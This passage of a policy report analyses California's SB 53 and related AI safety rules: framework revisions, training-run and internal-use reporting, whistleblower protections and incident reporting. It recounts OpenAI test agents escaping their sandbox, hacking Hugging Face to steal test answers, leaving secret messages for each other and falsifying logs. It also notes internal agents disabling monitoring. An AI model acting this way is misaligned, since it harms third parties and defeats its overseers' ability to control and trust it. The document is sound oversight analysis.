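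Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or relocated 75 per cent of the existing commitments that they materially changed. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together total about 250, slightly more than the 230 that were weakened, removed or relocated. A third of the new commitments came from Meta's revision alone, and a count cannot show whether a new commitment makes up for a lost one. Still, Zhu's results do not establish that frameworks as a whole are getting weaker.

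There is better evidence that companies announce strengthened commitments more readily than weakened ones. On the strict reading, the companies' accounts did not identify 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. The unidentified share was higher for weakened commitments in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

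The study's main weakness is its reliance on language models. Models from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding and then provided all the independent checks. No second human coded the documents, and Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. Agreement between the models was good on which changes were material but lower on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. On that second question, agreement for two models that checked a sample fell below the usual standard for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate depends on the distinction between full and partial announcement, so the lenient rate is safer. The Claude models also coded Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu has no comparable figure from another industry, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

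There is no sign that SB 53's duty to justify changes has led companies to explain them more fully. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

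This was Anthropic's largest revision. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally. But Zhu found that its explanation did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading, or 27 on the lenient one. One of those 27 changes removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

SB 53 did not prevent the change, because it does not require anyone to approve a developer's justification. The law may also never have covered the pause pledge. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose rules on updates follow the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. If that is the document the state would enforce, a company can make cautious promises in its legal framework and more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy that it can abandon without penalty.

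There are good reasons to let companies revise their promises. Developers learn which tests and safeguards work, and few would promise anything ambitious if they could never withdraw it. When promises are published, withdrawing one at least does some damage to a company's reputation, provided the public notices. The press will report that a company dropped a famous pledge, but probably not that it removed a list of capabilities.

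Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each. A redline, a copy of the document that marks every addition and deletion, would satisfy this duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu found that the redline for the next update, from 3.0 to 3.1, marked all five material changes, while the written summaries Anthropic published with it missed two.

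The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to this than California's SB 53 does. Signatories must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, and must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. But a company can meet the changelog requirement with a general line about a whole class of commitments, which was a common problem in Zhu's sample. Readers of a redline may also overlook one important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits. Still, a redline takes very little work to produce, and requiring one under SB 53 would make it easier to notice when developers loosen their promises.

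### Allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

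OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it released with the model. In that report, it described narrower conditions for the extra safeguards.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But it wrote the ambiguous commitment, then announced its own interpretation in the same report that readers would use to check its compliance. A court might interpret the framework differently, but the Midas Project cannot bring the case, because SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over this kind of breach, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

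The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter and on different legal grounds. His case centres on the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Bonta's office accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

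California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also alleges that OpenAI's conduct amounts to a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on either.

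OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit over the Hugging Face hack "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the hack to understand and address misaligned model activity (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His examples include detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

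The case suggests that published safety claims can have legal consequences even without SB 53. The older Unfair Competition Law may also suit the state better because it covers business practices in general, while SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risk and excuses honest and reasonable misstatements. Bonta can use the older law to seek court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits, which could matter far more to OpenAI than a fine.

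The suit also contains the clearest evidence so far of a gap between what a developer publishes and what it knows. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The higher figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. If the state's account is right, an official investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as the company had published. Bonta's office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions.

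Bonta is seeking fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting the violations differently could produce a much larger sum.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its report that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If prosecutors can use a company's candid reports against it, its lawyers will want fewer of them. Casper and colleagues described the same problem with product-safety records. A legal duty to publish partly solves this problem because the company can't stay silent, but it still decides how much detail to include.

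### Who checks the documents

California's SB 53 makes developers publish what they intend to do, but it requires no independent audit of whether they do it or whether their published claims are true. SB 1047 would have made audits mandatory. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* fairly criticizes SB 53's accountability provisions. It rates the law against ten principles of AI governance on a four-level scale, with three rated "partial", five "vague" and two "absent". But the ratings partly reflect the choice of principles, which include matters such as training data and explainability that SB 53 never set out to regulate.

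Outsiders do some of this work voluntarily. The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and researchers such as Stelling and Zhu compare the texts. But they are mostly limited to comparing published documents. If a company reports that a model passed a safety test, they cannot tell whether the company ran the test properly.

Illinois's audits will close part of this gap from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a test took place and what the results were. But the auditor will judge each developer against its own framework, so a company that promises little will find it easier to pass. If a framework commits a company only to consider a pause, an auditor can confirm only that someone considered it. Zhu also points out that an auditor who reads only the current version of a framework will treat every earlier, unannounced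 change as part of the baseline. Illinois could reduce this risk by telling auditors to examine the previous version as well.

Ziosi and her co-authors see SB 53 as a critical first step, but they also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make as it implements the law. The level of detail affects enforcement as well as public understanding, because a vague commitment is hard for an auditor to check or for the Attorney General to enforce.

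Industry opposition may be a smaller obstacle to stronger rules than it was in 2025. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, said in August 2026 that the law should go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the company might partly want to hinder its competitors. Whatever the motive, legislators now have less reason to assume published promises are the most that developers would accept.

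### Frameworks under smooth and sudden progress

Frameworks are most useful if capabilities grow smoothly. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of completing 80 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and its reports on three successive models give scores of 35, 50 and 65 per cent. Readers can see that the next model may reach the threshold. This gives the developer time to build the safeguards it promised, and legislators time to ask whether those safeguards are sufficient. Readers can also see if the developer raises the threshold to 90 per cent just before the next release.

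This only works if the developer keeps its tests and thresholds comparable from one model to the next, which SB 53 does not require. Google DeepMind's "2x" threshold was useful because outsiders could have compared it with a reasonable estimate of research speed. Without the number, the developer has much more freedom to decide afterward whether AI has substantially accelerated research. A legislature that expects smooth progress could make frameworks considerably more informative by requiring developers to keep reporting against old thresholds for a time after adopting new ones.

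Sudden progress is a harder test, because developers can only set specific thresholds for capabilities they have thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Companies concentrated on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A new model might have a dangerous ability that none of its developer's thresholds cover. If the developer missed the ability, or judged in good faith that it posed no catastrophic risk, the developer could release the model with an honest report and still comply with SB 53.

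The timetable would not help much either. A developer can publish its model report on the day of release, so the public may not learn of a jump in capability from one model to the next until customers are already using the new model. If the developer uses that model only internally, there may be no public report at all.

Some commitments would still help in this situation because they do not depend on predicting the capability. Developers could promise to search for abilities that are not on their lists. They could set thresholds well below the level they consider dangerous, so that a jump in capability is less likely to exceed the safety margin. They could also promise to pause whenever they cannot show that their safeguards are adequate. Stelling and colleagues consider all of these part of a good framework. However, most companies have promised little or nothing about searching for unlisted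 abilities, and they have kept their discretion over pausing. Anthropic has withdrawn the firmest part of its pledge to pause.

A framework would still give the Attorney General a written standard to use against a developer after a disaster, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make developers more careful. But SB 53's own penalty is a weak deterrent. It applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

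## Reporting on models before release

A developer's public report on a model may come only on the day of release. A government can learn about the model earlier if developers have to report large training runs or how they use unreleased models, or if an employee comes forward. California relies on internal-use reports and whistleblowers. The federal government began collecting information on training runs in 2024 and gave up the effort a year later.

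### The federal duty to report training runs

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing the most powerful AI models or intended to. The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), asked for much more than the size of a training run. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
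- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful abilities, such as helping someone obtain a biological weapon or spreading copies of itself.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a small specialised model could be dangerous in that field.

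Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set the initial threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model large enough to report. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The government could therefore use the cluster reports to see which owners were able to train a frontier model, even if they had not announced plans to.

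The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would also require regular reports (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, companies would have emailed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions on the topics in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

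The timetable would usually have given officials plenty of notice. Suppose a company decides in March to start a four-month training run on 1 September and to release the model the following spring. BIS would learn of the run from the company's 15 April email, four and a half months before training starts and about a year before the release. If the company instead decides on 20 April to start a run on 1 June, its next email is due on 15 July, six weeks into the run. Even then, BIS could ask its questions at once and have the answers by mid-August.

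Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to demand information from companies to study the industries that support national defence. A president could therefore create or end the duty without a vote in Congress. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had not yet finalised its proposed rule.

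### The European duty and California's omission

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act still requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training ends.

The European threshold is also more flexible. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing them. Under SB 53, a model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

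California's SB 53 uses computing power to decide who must comply, but it doesn't require a company to report that it has started training a model large enough to be covered, or to disclose the computing power later. The law lists what every transparency report must contain, including the developer's website address, but the list omits the size of the training run.

As a result, outsiders cannot reliably tell which companies the law covers. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Only OpenAI was publicly known to be a large frontier developer. Yet Anthropic's compliance framework follows the wording of SB 53, so Anthropic presumably believes the law applies to it.

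The Legislature was aware of the general problem, since the law requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers it. The Legislature could fix much of this now by requiring each transparency report to include a line stating whether the model exceeded 10^26 operations. This would add almost no work for developers, because they already have to make the calculation to know whether they must comply.

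### How much warning a training run gives

A report of a training run lists the developer, the amount of computing power and the expected dates. Officials can use this to estimate when the next generation of models will arrive and to decide which companies to question. The report doesn't show what the model will be able to do, and how well officials can guess depends on where its new capabilities come from.

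The report is most useful when capabilities come from scale. If a company whose last model used 2 × 10^26 operations announces a training run of 10^27, officials can expect a more capable model. They can roughly estimate from past models how much test scores will rise with a fivefold increase in computing power. They won't know exactly which new abilities to expect, but they will have months to prepare tests and hire people to run them.

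Better algorithms weaken the signal, because they let a company reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the necessary computing power falls to a third of its previous level every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take:

- 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year;
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years;
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

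A new model with this capability would fall below the American threshold within the first year and below the European one during the third. Officials would stop receiving reports on such models just as more companies could afford them. An agency can lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then receive many reports on models that nobody considers dangerous any more.

Developers also improve a model after its initial training, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. SB 53 counts this later training towards the total. The Commerce Department's proposed rule also counted fine-tuning as training, but its definition of a "training run" did not specify whether companies had to add successive runs together. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and 3 × 10^25 in later training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would make it a frontier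 developer in California. Under the proposed federal rule, it could have argued that it had nothing to report because neither run exceeded 10^26.

Ranking models by computing power alone can mislead officials about which is more capable. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released that February, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could gain more, at that point, from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run.

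But this case also shows why the figure is worth having. Epoch had to estimate it because OpenAI does not publish it. A government that received the true number before release would have seen that OpenAI's new flagship model was trained with less computing power than the last one, and would have had good reason to ask OpenAI what it had changed.

A training-run report gives no warning when a developer improves a model's results by using more computing power to run it. Without new training, the developer can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or run thousands of copies on the same problem. Reports on computing clusters would help a little, since the size of a company's clusters limits how many copies it can run.

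These reports give the most warning when progress is smooth and comes from scale. A sudden jump is more likely to surprise officials if it comes from a new training method or a new way of using an existing model. The federal proposal partly made up for this by letting BIS ask follow-up questions about test results and dangerous abilities. BIS would have learned from the quarterly email which companies to question, and could have learned from their answers what the models could do, at least after the companies had models to test.

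### Voluntary testing

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Whether the order covers a model depends on classified tests of its hacking ability rather than the computing power used to train it. Officials who test a model themselves do not have to infer its abilities from the size of its training run or trust the developer's results.

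However, developers can refuse, and the final order forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration had abandoned an earlier version after companies complained of overregulation. One outline had asked for 90 days of access. The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

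Because the order concentrates on cybersecurity, the tests may not reveal other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The review also takes place when a developer is preparing to share a model, so it could miss models that developers keep for themselves. Requiring developers to report training runs would complement the voluntary tests, because officials would know which models they had not seen, even though developers could still choose not to submit them.

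### Reports on internal use

A company's most capable model is often one the public can't use. In the July 2026 incident, one of the models running OpenAI's agents was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers will usually be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if developers use AI to speed up their own research.

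A wide gap could be dangerous even if the models behave as their developers intend. The Institute for Progress points out that a company far ahead of everyone else could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, or a great deal of economic power. It calls this risk speculative, but outsiders can't judge how real it is without knowing what models the company has.

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could supply some of this information, but SB 53 doesn't specify what they must contain. Cal OES's public guidance, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting them and otherwise just repeats the statutory wording. A company could probably comply with a few general paragraphs.

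Another problem is that the duty covers only "any assessment" that a developer has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. The developer's safety framework offers some protection, because a developer that promises an assessment every quarter cannot legally skip one, but a vaguer promise offers much less protection.

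### What an internal-use report could contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions for developers to answer about any model they use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems that train and run them. The questions would also cover models that are available to the public. This scope is sensible because a model with access to a company's training systems can do damage there whether or not customers can use it.

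The questions cover the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies and how it governs their use. Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not want to answer all 15, so they suggest giving priority to four:

- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in areas such as cyberattacks?
- What share of the changes to the company's process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?
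- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?

Unlike a training-run report, the comparison with public models would reveal a jump in capability whether it came from scale, a better algorithm or more computing power when the model is used. The share of changes that experts review would be useful as a trend. If it fell from 90 to 60 to 20 per cent in three successive reports, officials could see that people were losing oversight of how the next model was made, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

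The full list also includes the share of the computing power a company uses to run models internally that goes to its internally deployed models. A sharp rise in this share could show that the company was automating its research. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the exact figures confidential if necessary, because competitors who saw a rise might rush to automate their own research. Companies would then publish only general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

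Charnock and colleagues want companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use their models changes significantly. The sooner reports would matter most if progress were sudden. The Institute for Progress describes a worst case in which every week, or even every day, brings a jump as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If the jumps were weekly, a 90-day report would cover about a dozen of them. But Charnock and colleagues have not settled what counts as a significant change, and the company would have to notice the change and decide to report it.

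A regulator would also struggle to check the answers. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have reported vulnerabilities it did not know about. METR has since examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' cooperation. SB 53 gives officials no right to this kind of access.

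Charnock and colleagues underestimate companies' incentives to mislead. They think these incentives are weak because regulators could later use a false report against a company, but they also expect companies to be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards. A company can also make a report reassuring by leaving things out, as California alleges OpenAI did when it publicly disclosed only some of its testing incidents. Confidential reports might be more candid, since they do less harm to a company's reputation, but fewer people can spot what is missing from them.

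The proposal does not estimate what the reports would cost. Its authors expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. They also expect later reports to be cheaper for companies that already write detailed documents about their models.

### Who can read the internal-use summaries

According to the California State Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 made the internal-use summaries confidential instead of public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help hackers, and perhaps the models themselves, evade the monitoring. But California restricts the summaries more tightly than its other confidential reports.

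The law lets officials share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but it does not extend this permission to internal-use summaries. It requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but does not require it to review the summaries. The agency also doesn't have to include the summaries in its annual public report, even in anonymous form.

California's law doesn't specify whether the staff allowed to see the quarterly summaries could include the Attorney General's lawyers, who are responsible for penalising developers that fail to submit a compliant summary. A summary might contain the first official notice that a company's internal model has become far more capable than anything on the market, but California has no clear procedure for sharing that notice with anyone outside Cal OES.

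Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions hard to understand. They argue that internal-use reports are perhaps the most likely to contain information relevant to national security. States often lack the expertise and authority to deal with such threats, so the federal government will usually have to take the lead. They also suggest sharing information with allies. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act already allows European authorities to make confidentiality agreements with other countries for this purpose.

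Their criticism is persuasive because sharing a report takes little extra work once a company has written it. The Legislature could add internal-use summaries to the list of documents that Cal OES may pass on, and keep the existing instruction to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security first. Companies might respond by writing vaguer summaries, so it would help if the Legislature also specified what they must contain.

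### Whistleblowers

A company can only report what it knows and is willing to write down, but an employee may be able to tell the authorities what the company has overlooked, played down or hidden. SB 53 protects employees differently depending on their job.

| Who | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
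| "Covered employee", whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | No protection under SB 53 | None |

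All employees can therefore help to enforce the disclosure duties. Any employee can tell the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company has published a misleading account of its safety tests, ignored its framework or failed to report an incident on time. LawAI notes that employees previously had no legal protection for correcting a company's claims about its safety framework. This protection partly makes up for the lack of independent audits in California, since an employee may know whether a test described in a published report took place.

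The special protection for covered employees matters most when a company has obeyed the law but is still doing something dangerous. It covers reports of danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, while the company has to report only on its frontier models. If better algorithms make a smaller model dangerous, an employee could warn the state about it even though the company has no duty to.

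It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. It could also cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A programmer who notices that an internal model has become alarmingly good at hacking might not know whether the law protects them until a court decides.

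Contractors have no such protection, although frontier companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in new models. The California State Assembly attributes this exclusion to the late amendments too. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The gap is serious because contractors may be among the few people outside the permanent staff who have used a model before its release.

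The danger also has to be very large. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that it results from a catastrophic risk, and few people could confidently say whether an unreleased model might cause harm on that scale. The law also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. By contrast, LawAI points out, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and applies to a serious danger to even one person.

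An employee who loses their job after speaking out has a fairly strong case in court. They have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

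The financial penalties are weaker. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. LawAI expects a successful employee to also receive damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts long and expensive disputes over the remedies. SB 53 preserves remedies available under other state laws, which supports LawAI's view, but that might not reassure an employee deciding whether to risk a career.

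SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel that employees can use to report concerns. Employees need only act in good faith to use it, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for the concern. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished them. To report outside the company, employees can call the Attorney General's hotline. SB 53 itself does not protect a covered employee who takes a concern to a journalist.

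State officials can share a covered employee's report much more freely than a company's internal-use summary. If a company sends Cal OES a reassuring summary but a covered employee tells the Attorney General that the model is dangerous, the state may forward the employee's account to the federal government. From January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an anonymized annual summary of these employee reports.

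Whistleblower protection places little burden on a company unless it retaliates, and an employee can report a sudden jump in capability without waiting for the end of a quarter. But someone has to notice the jump, understand it and be willing to come forward. The Institute for Progress warns that automating AI research could reduce human oversight. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, very few employees may know enough to report a problem.

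## Reporting critical safety incidents

Incident reports give officials information about things that have already gone wrong, while safety frameworks and model reports describe what could. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being told to. A state official later said the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

### From the event to the report

A developer has to notice an event involving a frontier model and conclude that it meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident before reporting it to Cal OES. The report is due within 15 days of discovery.

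SB 53 does not directly require developers to look for incidents. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company identifies them, but the company chooses the method. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer that learns in September about an attack in May can still report on time. The law does not define discovery, so a developer could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when its lawyers decide that the event counts as one, perhaps weeks after its engineers noticed it.

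The report can be very short. Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must contain the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

Members of the public can submit reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Public reports could be useful because the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does. But Cal OES only has to review reports from developers, and a victim often won't know whose model was responsible.

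Cal OES's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Keeping the summary anonymous will be difficult because only a handful of companies have to report. Readers may guess which company was involved if Cal OES describes an incident in useful detail, but totals alone will not teach other developers how to prevent the same failure. SB 53 does not authorise officials to send the original reports to other developers.

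### The four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

| Event | Harm required | Example outside the category |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | A foreign government steals the weights, but nobody is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A model carries out a cyberattack that costs $900 million |
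| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Agents escape and disable a company's servers for a week |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides its actions in a test designed to see whether it would |

Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm, but the amount varies widely. If a developer loses control of a model, one minor injury makes the event reportable. If the only harm is financial, the loss must exceed $1 billion, unless the deception category applies.

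Arnold and Llerena object that the government and the public would learn little new from a law covering only mass harm. That is mostly right, though people might know about a disaster without knowing that an AI model contributed to it. If someone released a pathogen, the AI developer's logs might contain the only evidence that a model had helped.

The requirement that harm has occurred also weakens SB 53's 24-hour deadline. A developer has to alert the authorities within a day if a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to attack a hospital the next morning. Nobody has been injured yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and the deadline does not apply. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but the deadline ought to cover this kind of emergency.

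### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, and on a more capable, unreleased model. They got out of the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

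Mission Local reported that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own.

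The public therefore first heard about the incident from the victim. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, public disclosure might have depended entirely on OpenAI.

OpenAI later published a report and gave outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, limited access to investigate. The researchers examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Even so, their findings were far more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required OpenAI to send to Cal OES.

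### Whether California's law covered it

The agents injured nobody and apparently caused little financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. All of its conditions must be met, including the easily overlooked first one, that the model be a frontier model. In commentary published with its piece *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI notes that public data does not confirm whether the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the breach exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did not, OpenAI could have argued that the model's most important actions were outside the law.

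**Deception of the developer.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR provided much stronger evidence of deception when it reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs. A court might still ask whether the agents falsified the logs to defeat monitoring or for some other reason, such as tricking the system that scored their answers.

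The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports their reading, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it was not meant to test whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. If KQED's reading were correct, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a safety test.

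The hardest condition to satisfy is **materially increased catastrophic risk**. The incident resembled the catastrophes SB 53 describes, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it also had to demonstrate that a catastrophe as large as the law describes had become materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability raise the potential harm somewhat, and that this incident was far from harm on that scale. SB 53 also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. OpenAI might compare the risk with that from its previous model, or with what it had believed about this model the day before.

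This kind of incident is reportable only if it meets all three conditions. Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is an 80 per cent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 per cent chance that it would reject the evaluation exception, and a 30 per cent chance that it would find the necessary increase in risk. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 19 per cent. The lawyers could therefore advise against reporting even though they thought two of the three conditions were probably met.

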